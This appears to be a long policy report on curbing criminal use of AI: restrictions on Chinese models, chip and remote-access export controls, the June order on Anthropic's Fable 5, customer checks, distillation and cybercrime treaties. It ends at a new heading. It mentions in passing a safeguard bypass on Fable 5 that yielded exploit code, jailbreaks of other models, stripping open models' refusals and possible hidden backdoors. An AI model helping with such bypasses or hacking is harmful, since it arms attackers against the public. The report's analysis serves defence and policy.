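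The Commerce Department has more direct power over hosts, because its Information and Communications Technology and Services programme can prohibit the use of foreign technology that threatens national security. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* gives two precedents. In June 2024 the department banned products from the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. In January 2025 it banned a whole category, connected-car technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to services in China.

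Restricting Chinese models would be expensive for the companies that use them. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, and they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. A criminal abroad would have no such costs unless they also depended on an American host.

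### The dispute after Kimi K3

American officials had tried to restrict Chinese models before. In 2025, according to Axios, they considered the order on hosts, additions to the Entity List, a warning from the NSA and the White House cyber office, and supply-chain rules aimed at open models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of those colleagues later left, and Kimi K3 prompted officials to revive the effort.

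Kimi K3 scored close to the leading American models at a much lower price. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it, which Moonshot denied. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much influence. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the measures officials then floated: a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions, a ban on government use, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure rules, and pressure through congressional hearings.

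On 27 July, 179 technology companies published a letter defending access to open-weight models. The number of signatories later passed 230, including OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open models but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Many of the signatories sell or build on open models, and Anthropic competes with those models, so each group had money at stake.

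The administration stopped short of a ban. Its August framework for reviewing new models excluded open models, and the September advisory carried no penalties. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation or barred businesses from using Chinese models, CTB with Zhou Zhou report. The administration has since put more pressure on Chinese developers' supply of computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

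The two House committees published their report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that a model may be harder to remove than a radio mast because people can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Their recommendations include building American alternatives and finding out which models companies are running.

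Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Beijing is itself considering restricting overseas access to China's leading models.

### Restrict Chinese models, test every model, or keep access open

Senator Tom Cotton, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for restriction in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July. The Pentagon already bars its staff and contractors from using DeepSeek. Cotton (2026) wants to extend that ban to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government, partly to create demand for American alternatives. His main security argument is that a model could contain a hidden backdoor that an audit might miss. This is a serious argument about protecting the government's suppliers, but in the letter he does not discuss criminals who use the models against other people.

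*Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while American models refused nearly all of them. The paper opposes an immediate ban because it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. It proposes that the government first publish test results, then turn them into standards, and only then restrict the models that fail. This evidence would also make a restriction easier to defend in court.

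The author doubts that any Chinese model would come close to passing, though GLM-5.2's better refusal results are some evidence against this. Some American models might also fail, given the jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini.

*Regulate, Don't Ban* therefore proposes applying the same tests to every capable model, open or closed, wherever it came from. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether it might escape human control, and the government could withdraw a model if a fault appeared later. China could hardly call this discrimination, because it has its own compulsory assessment. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds that requiring tests for entry to the American market would give Washington leverage in safety talks.

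The usual objection is that offenders can strip an open model's safeguards after it passes a test. MacCarthy replies that people can also undo a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or further training. This only partly answers the objection, because a closed model's developer can withdraw the training service or close the account. Testers could instead measure what an open model can do with its refusals removed. But the most capable open models might then all fail, and a neutral test would effectively ban them. A developer could still pass by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with cyberattack material for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

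In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restriction can make misuse harder to see. If a government limits access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules. Countries that cannot afford to train their own models would suffer most. Gomes prefers to allow wide distribution and build checks into the chips that run the models.

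The paper offers several pieces of evidence for displacement. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Programs such as Ollama let people run models where no cloud company can monitor them. When the research company Gartner surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

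None of this evidence compares malicious use before and after a government restricted a model. The smuggling case concerns hardware, and most of the employees in the survey were probably trying to do their jobs. The evidence makes it plausible that a ban would lead ordinary users to hide their use, but it is little guide to criminals, many of whom are already hiding. Gomes also accepts that some people would evade oversight even if a supervised alternative existed, and that the features that make open weights useful to poorer countries also let people remove the safeguards.

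### Do surviving copies defeat a ban?

Opponents of a ban say it would come too late. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that offenders still need a repository to download the model from or a cloud to run it on, and American law can reach the largest repositories and cloud providers. He also points out that governments ban child abuse images even though criminals still obtain them.

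That comparison supports both sides, because a ban can make something rare while leaving it available to determined people. The ban on abuse images deters many people and lets the police act, but offenders on dark-web forums still share models for making them.

Keeping a copy is also much easier than running one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If somebody compresses each to half a byte, the weights take up:

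2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The compressed model, at 1,400 gigabytes, fits on an ordinary external hard drive. To run it at a useful speed, however, its owner would want to hold all of it in the memory of graphics processors. That would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5), before allowing for working memory, and most individuals would have to rent them. A model of 8 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop.

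The claim is correct for an offender who has a copy of the model and somewhere to run it, but not for the many people who want to use it through a website or connect an application to it without managing hardware. A ban on domestic hosting would inconvenience nearly all of these people, most of whom are lawful users.

An American ban on hosting Chinese models would have affected few of the best-documented offenders. The Zhuhai operator used DeepSeek's own service. CopyCop apparently ran small versions of Meta's Llama on private servers, and KT Smart Translation used American models. The two House committees cite reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban would have affected that attack only if the attacker had rented the model from an American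 company.

A restriction would have its best chance against opportunists, people with little skill or money who use whatever service is easiest. For them, the host's safeguards matter more than where the model was made. Most of the models that 10a Labs counted as stripped of their safeguards derived from Western ones, so a rule that covered only Chinese models would leave opportunists many others to use. Duties on hosts that applied to every model would cover more of the problem.

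Downloaded copies become outdated because they don't improve by themselves and defenders gradually repair the flaws they can exploit. But this helps only if the developer stops publishing better models, and an American order to Hugging Face would not prevent a Chinese company from publishing its next model in China.

### Measuring whether misuse fell or moved

Recorded misuse of a model will probably fall after a government restricts it. This alone is poor evidence of success, because offenders may have switched to another model or host. To tell whether misuse fell overall, analysts need several measures, collected from before the restriction takes effect.

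| What to measure | Possible sources | Sign of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of the restricted model | Hosts' abuse records, seized devices, exposed servers | Falls |
| Misuse of other models and through foreign hosts | The same sources | Rises soon afterwards |
| Total harm, whichever model caused it | Victims' reports, insurance claims, incident responders | Stays close to its earlier trend |
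| Price of access to capable, unguarded models | Monitoring of criminal markets | Little or no lasting rise |
| Lawful use of the restricted model | Company disclosures, surveys | Falls while harm does not |

The analysts also need a comparison group that the restriction did not affect, such as similar crimes in another country, because AI misuse may be growing anyway. They can then estimate how much moved:

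share displaced = rise elsewhere above the expected level ÷ fall in misuse of the restricted model below the expected level

Suppose a country bans domestic hosting of a model. Before the ban, it recorded 100 incidents a quarter involving that model and 40 involving other models. Afterwards, it records 30 and 90. Incidents in the comparison country rose by 10% over the same period, so the expected figures without the ban are 110 and 44. Misuse of the restricted model is 80 incidents below the expected level, and misuse of other models is 46 above it. About 58% of those 80 incidents (46 ÷ 80) appear to have moved to other models. The total is 120 incidents, 22% below the expected 154.

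Even that 22% might not be real. Suppose investigators discover 20% of incidents on hosted services but only 2% of those on private machines. The 34 incidents that disappeared from the records would then represent about 170 real ones (34 ÷ 0.2). If all 170 had moved to private copies, investigators would have discovered only three or four of them, and the figures would look almost the same as if the ban had worked. Total harm therefore matters more than any count of incidents by model, because victims lose the same money whether or not an investigator can identify the software.

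Total harm is also an imperfect measure because most fraud and hacking may not involve the restricted model, so a real effect could be too small to detect. Analysts can look for the effect in the kinds of crime where the model was most commonly used. They can also follow individual offenders when seized devices or dated logs show whether they gave up, waited, or switched to another model after losing access. A few dozen such histories would be better evidence of displacement than a national total, though they would overrepresent people who got caught.

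If a stronger open model appears a month after the ban, misuse would shift from the old model to the new one anyway, which could also be mistaken for displacement by the ban. Comparison with a country that has no ban helps, because offenders there could use the new model too. A government could also phase in a restriction, starting with some hosts or models, and compare them with the rest before extending it.

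The baseline level of use and abuse before a restriction is the hardest part to reconstruct later. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they use, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely people use open models. A regulator would have to ask hosts for usage and abuse records, and repositories for download counts, covering at least several months before the restriction begins.

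## Controlling chips, cloud computing and access to leading models

Export controls apply to what leaves a country, unlike rules on hosting and purchasing, which apply to people inside it. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad, and the government can refuse it or attach conditions. The United States has applied these controls to AI chips, the computing power that data centres rent out, and AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

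### Chips and rented computing

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but in January 2026 it relaxed its policy on certain other chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews licence applications for these chips case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. A seller can ship at most half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must also check its own customers to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

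The controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as on where the chips go. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that a supplier needs a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China, Russia or Iran.

Until November, however, a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, a view it repeated in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import American chips and rent them to a company in Beijing. WDBO's *Trump administration moves to restrict China from indirect access to AI technology* (2026), an Associated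 Press story, gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials also suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued on 16 November and in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap. (The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.) It has two main parts:

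- **Data centres.** Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will give companies from D:5 countries or Macau a significant amount of computing power. Data centres must find out who their end users are and who directly or indirectly owns them.
- **Five countries.** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

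The data-centre rule does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already serve the affected customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS attached the control to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A data centre that bought its chips lawfully can still need a licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. BIS's main leverage over a foreign data centre is therefore the supply of new chips, which matters less to an operator that already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable.

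The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across data centres that work together as one. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 of these chips:

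12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

### The June order on Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards, and released the same model with fewer safeguards to a small group of approved cyber defenders as Claude Mythos 5. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence for any foreign person to use either version, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

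The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if these results are right, foreign hackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. The government may have feared a more serious bypass. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports of concern that a group linked to China might reach Mythos's abilities through such a bypass.

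#### The legal basis and the court challenge

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

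The order went beyond the usual reading of both provisions. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to three opinions that were still on BIS's website. Although the section on military intelligence concerns particular countries, the order applied to foreigners from every country. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

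Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), arguing that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other laws (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

#### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, which let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than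 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work.

Lifting the order did not settle whether the government had the power to issue it. Nationality was also a poor test for controlling malicious use. It would exclude a security team at a Canadian hospital but admit an American fraudster, or a foreign hacker using an American's stolen account. The exemption of 26 June was better targeted because it depended on who the customers were and what they did.

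### Why controls written for goods fit models badly

Governments designed export controls mainly for physical goods and the technology needed to make them. The controls are hard to apply to AI, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), partly because of how they define what is covered. Control lists describe items by their technical specifications. Unlisted software can still be controlled if it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled level of performance.

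A model that a weapons maker trained on its own military data might meet these tests. A general-purpose model is much harder to classify, because people can use the same weights to write an exploit or translate a letter. SIPRI warns that controls on all widely useful models would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

Enforcement is also harder. A company can send a model abroad without anything passing through customs, so the authorities may need digital forensics to prove that it did. Some researchers and companies may not realise they are exporters.

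Export controls also generally exempt software and information that are already public. The January 2025 US rule on model weights, part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, did the same. It covered only closed-weight models, so developers could still publish weights for anyone to download (JD Supra, 2025). The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed its classification for model weights.

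"Catch-all" controls can apply to unlisted software if it is intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They are more useful when a seller deals with a known customer than when a developer publishes model weights and does not know who will download them.

SIPRI recommends that governments specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, publish guidance on the "required" and "specially designed" tests, and add particularly sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to control lists. It also suggests wider controls on sales to high-risk users, including those who might use AI to violate human rights. These changes could help prevent the sale of surveillance systems to repressive governments, but they would do little about fraud, since scammers mostly need ordinary translation and chat.

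### Know-your-customer checks

A know-your-customer check requires a provider to verify who a customer is before serving them. The November rule requires a version of this check, mainly to find out whether large customers have Chinese or other restricted owners, so a criminal from an unrestricted country could pass it easily. Controls on malicious use also have to cover what customers do with the service and whether they pass it on to others.

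*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, 2026) draws on the American think tank's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to add spyware to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the controls loosely. Spyware companies set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream used one to reach European customers. Founders and employees also moved to new companies when their old ones attracted scrutiny.

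The Atlantic Council sees a similar pattern in AI, citing a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the list restricts military purchasing, not AI companies' sales to listed firms' subsidiaries.

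The comparison is imperfect, since the spyware companies were sellers avoiding controls on their own exports, while Alibaba and the others were buyers. But in both cases a check on one company name misses the people and businesses behind it. A useful check would therefore go further:

1. **Identify the customer.** For a company, confirm its registration, headquarters and real business. For an individual, confirm their identity.
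2. **Trace the owners.** Follow the chain of companies to the ultimate parent and the people who control it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises chip exporters and resellers to do this for end users as well as direct customers.
3. **Screen the people.** Compare owners and senior managers, as well as company names, with lists of restricted parties. This can catch someone who has moved to a new company.
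4. **Find out who will use the service.** A reseller should have to check its own customers and give the original provider enough information to verify that it does.
5. **Compare the customer's account with its behaviour.** A small translation business that suddenly sends millions of programming requests needs an explanation. So do dozens of apparently unrelated accounts that share a payment card.
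6. **Act and check again.** Limit or close suspicious accounts, keep records for investigators, and repeat the checks when ownership or use changes.

Providers see different parts of a customer's activity. A company that rents out bare servers knows who pays for them but may not know which model the customer runs. A model's developer sees the requests, but only a reseller may know who sent them. The fourth step therefore matters for scam tools such as KT Smart Translation, whose individual requests can look harmless. A reseller that deliberately serves criminals will lie, so the original provider needs to audit it or require it to identify its customers.

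Full checks on every customer would be expensive and intrusive, and would exclude some lawful users who lack documents. Providers could instead do light checks on people who occasionally use a weak model, and more thorough ones on customers who want large amounts of computing power or a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic already makes a similar distinction by offering Fable 5 to the public but Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

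Even thorough checks can't stop every offender. Hackers steal accounts from customers who have passed the checks, and people who run small models on their own computers have no provider to check them.

### Distillation

Identity checks also make it harder to copy a closed model through distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the Senate banking committee, accusing Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. On average, that is fewer than 1,200 exchanges per account:

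29,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,160

A limit on each account would probably not have stopped the copying, because a busy programmer could plausibly send as many requests as each of these accounts did. To stop it, Anthropic would have had to recognise that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic has also reportedly acted against Chinese distillation through subsidiaries in Singapore. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba that month because it suspected distillation.

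Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and its figures measure how much Alibaba allegedly copied, not how much Alibaba's models improved as a result. The effect on malicious use depends on that improvement. If distillation gives an open-weight model the abilities of a closed one, offenders can use those abilities without facing the closed model's filters or account bans.

Developers can also make the copied material less useful. Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5's safeguards send some distillation requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead, so the copier learns from a weaker model. Such a filter can give lawful users worse answers if it mistakes their requests for distillation.

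### What chip controls can slow

Training a leading model takes far more computing power than using one, so chip controls affect developers much more than most offenders. With 760 H100 chips, the November rule's threshold, a developer would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. This assumes that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

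10^25 ÷ (760 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 385 days

Training such a model in a few months takes several times as many chips, and the rule would cover a data centre that rented them to a Chinese company. But running a compressed copy of Kimi K3 would take about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which is about 2% of the threshold if the chips are H100s.

Many offenders don't need to rent chips because they can pay per use for access to a model. AISI estimated the cost of each 100-million-token run of its simulated attacks at the developers' advertised prices. The last column shows this estimate multiplied by 1,000.

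| Model | One run | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $1,190 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $46,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | about $85,000 |

If a chip shortage tripled DeepSeek's price, 1,000 runs would still cost less than $3,600, which a criminal group or many individuals could afford. If it tripled GLM-5.2's price, the same number of runs would cost $138,000, which might deter a lone hacker but not a government.

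A model that is cheap to run may still fail to complete an attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheap but performed poorly in these simulations, and GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through the attack on a company network. AISI also compared pairs of models on the cost of narrower hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The open models are therefore much cheaper for work they can do reliably. Actual costs may differ, because AISI ran the open models through other providers and a developer can change its advertised price.

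Chip controls might restrict very large criminal services, such as a company that wanted to run the biggest open models for thousands of customers. They would hardly affect someone who carries out a few hundred attacks or runs a small model on a laptop. They also cannot remove abilities from models that people have already downloaded.

#### Does slower training give defenders more time?

The main reply is that chip controls can usefully delay the next open-weight model, even if offenders can still use today's models. BIS says it wants to make it harder for companies from the restricted countries to train advanced models. If a shortage of chips delayed the next comparable open model by three months, a capability lag of 4 to 7 months would become 7 to 10, giving defenders more time to repair software. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects its major releases to slow down if it loses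 its overseas computing, which suggests that such a delay is realistic.

The history of the lag gives this argument less support. The United States has restricted advanced chips for China since October 2022, yet the lag in hacking ability that AISI measured was shorter in 2026 than in 2025. The controls may still have helped, since the lag might otherwise have been even shorter. Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad throughout that period. Developers can make up for a chip shortage by training more efficiently or distilling other companies' models. The delay also helps defenders only if the strongest open models come from China, and an American or European developer could publish an equally capable one without a licence under the November rule.

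The rule will make the argument easier to test. If the rule works, the lag should grow for models that Chinese developers train after the February 2027 deadline. Researchers will have to allow for models already in training by then and for other pressure on the same companies.

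## Pursuing sellers, operators and their money abroad

Export licences and customer checks work on companies that want to keep trading lawfully. People who sell face-swapping software to scammers have little to lose by ignoring these controls, so a government has to find those sellers or cut off their money and customers. But police have no authority in another country without its government's permission, and most of the measures in this section depend on that government's help.

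### From complaint to arrest

A case against someone abroad normally goes through five steps. The newest rules for these steps are in the UN cybercrime convention, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025). The convention is not yet in force, but most of its methods come from older treaties.

1. Preserve the data. Companies routinely delete logs, so investigators first ask the other country to have them kept. They must name the offence and the data, and say that a formal request will follow. Each country has to staff a contact point day and night for such requests. This step stalls if nobody knows where the data is, or if the offender ran a downloaded model at home and no company has any logs.
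2. Locate the operator. Billing details, subscriber records and domain registrations can lead from a website to a person. False names, shell companies and cryptocurrency can end the trail.
3. Check that the act is a crime in both countries, a condition called dual criminality. A country may refuse to help if its own law does not forbid the act, though it can choose to help anyway. Hacking and fraud rarely cause trouble here, but new AI offences can. Many countries have no equivalent of Britain's ban on AI models made for producing child abuse images, for example.
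4. Request the evidence. In mutual legal assistance, one government formally asks another to search premises, seize devices or obtain records. The other government can refuse if it thinks helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. It has to give reasons for a refusal and otherwise act "as soon as possible", but there is no fixed deadline, so a reluctant government can simply be slow.
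5. Seek an arrest and trial. The other country can extradite the suspect or hold the trial itself. Many countries do not extradite their own citizens, and a government that protects the offender will do neither.

Only a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. The Council, a European human rights organisation separate from the EU, attributes this to the territorial limits of police powers and the difficulty of getting evidence that may be in several countries or an unknown one.

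### The three cybercrime treaties

| Treaty | Status in December 2026 | What it adds for AI-enabled crime | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention (2001) | In force, with 82 parties at the last count in June | Shared offences that apply whatever technology the offender used; powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime | Many governments in poorer countries see it as a European treaty |
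| Second Additional Protocol (2022) | Not in force; 52 signatories, 4 ratifications | Direct requests to foreign companies for a customer's identity | Fewer checks by the company's own government |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime (2025) | Not in force; 96 signatories, 3 of the 40 ratifications it needs | A route to countries outside the Budapest system | It could help governments pursue critics abroad |

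#### Budapest and its protocol

The Budapest Convention does not mention AI, but its offences cover much AI-enabled crime. In June 2026 the committees that oversee the convention and a separate child-protection treaty issued a joint statement on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Both treaties already require countries to criminalise such images, even if the child shown does not exist, according to the Council of Europe's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Exploitation and Sexual Abuse Material* (2026).

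The Budapest Convention's main weakness is its membership. China, India and Russia have not joined and probably won't, according to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's *From Budapest to Hanoi* (2025). The paper adds that companies and rights groups generally trust the convention because they know how countries have interpreted it for over 20 years and because many of its members are democracies. The project that supports the work of the convention's oversight committee was due to run out of funds by January 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026).

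The Second Additional Protocol would speed up the second step. Police could ask a foreign registrar for the identity of whoever registered a scam website, or ask a foreign service provider for a subscriber's details, without first going through the other government. The protocol also provides for joint investigations and faster help in emergencies. In April 2026, Costa Rica became the fourth country to ratify it.

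Direct requests are faster partly because they can bypass an official who might have stopped an abusive request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to this while governments were drafting the protocol. The Council of Europe responds that the protocol has its own safeguards for human rights and personal data.

#### The UN Convention

Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, reported on 4 December that 96 countries had signed the UN Convention and three had ratified it. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam on its page *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Cambodia, China, Russia and Belarus have signed, so the convention could eventually open a legal route to several countries that the older treaty does not reach.

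The United States has not signed the convention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo warned in 2025 that this would greatly weaken it, because most of the data that foreign governments want is stored on American territory. Most evidence of AI misuse is probably stored there too, since many offenders use American models. Countries in the Budapest system can still request that evidence from the United States, but others would need a separate agreement.

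The UN Convention covers some AI-enabled crimes much better than others:

- Hacking and online fraud are clearly covered. The fraud article includes deception that makes someone act against their own interests and lose property.
- The article on selling criminal tools covers only programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking and similar attacks. A seller of a model built for hacking could fall under it, but a seller of face-swapping software for scams would not. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those on helping a fraud.
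- Countries may limit the child-abuse offence to images of real children, which would leave out some AI-generated images.
- The article on intimate images of adults defines one as a sexual "visual recording" that was private when someone made it. A fake nude based on a public holiday photograph may not fit, although the words "made by any means" give prosecutors an argument.

Countries can also opt out of parts of the convention. Qatar has rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images.

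Beyond these offences, countries would have to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. This could help with AI offences that the convention does not list, but it is also the provision that most worries rights groups. Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), which 19 organisations signed, warns that many governments impose such sentences for criticism of the government, investigative journalism or same-sex relationships. The groups also object that the convention has no way to suspend a country that systematically abuses it, and that it does too little to protect security researchers.

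Its defenders reply that it has stronger safeguards than earlier UN crime treaties. A country can refuse a request if it has good reason to believe it is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. An essay in Just Security adds that a coalition of democracies largely determined the final text and kept out the speech offences that Russia, China and Iran wanted. The protection still depends largely on which country receives the request, because a repressive government is unlikely to refuse to help another find a dissident.

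The rights groups therefore want countries to insist on dual criminality, meaning that the act must be a crime in both countries, before they cooperate. This would protect a journalist whose work is legal in the country that receives the request, but it can also block a case over fake nude images if only one of the countries has banned them. It would be safer for countries to keep the condition and agree on a narrow offence of making or sharing such images than to drop the condition.

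Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes China's proposal to criminalise the deliberate spreading of false information with AI. China also suggests making companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services liable if they knew, or should have known, that a customer was using their services for crime. This liability could put pressure on the businesses that scam-tool sellers rely on, but governments could easily use the false-information offence against political speech. Russia proposes a longer list of offences, including extremism and criminal uses of AI.

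### Measures that need no foreign consent

A government can impose financial sanctions without asking the country where the offender lives. It freezes any of the offender's assets within its reach and forbids its citizens and companies to deal with the offender. Foreign banks often comply too, to protect their access to dollars. Sanctions affect almost everything a target does with money, whereas the trade blacklisting of AI developers restricts what they can buy. Sanctions hurt someone who owns banks and foreign property much more than a programmer who keeps cryptocurrency in a private wallet.

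Payment companies can close a seller's account, but many sellers of scam tools avoid banks and cards. The big Chinese-language scam markets on Telegram accept only USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Its issuer can freeze coins in a wallet that investigators have identified, so sellers have a reason to keep moving their money to new wallets.

App stores and advertising networks control how ordinary customers find a product. Weatherbed's *Meta cracks down on nudify apps after being exposed* reports that Meta sued a business that advertised apps for making fake nude images. The lawsuit came a week after an investigation found hundreds of such apps advertised on Meta's platforms, which suggests that Meta's own checks were missing many of them. Removing advertisements does less to stop professional scammers, who already know which Telegram channels to use.

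A court or regulator can also order internet providers to block a website. This deters casual visitors, but others can use a virtual private network to get around the block. The operator can also move the site to a new address or, like KT Smart Translation, keep several near-identical sites. Blocking the website doesn't affect a copy of the service that runs inside Telegram.

### Huione and the Prince Group

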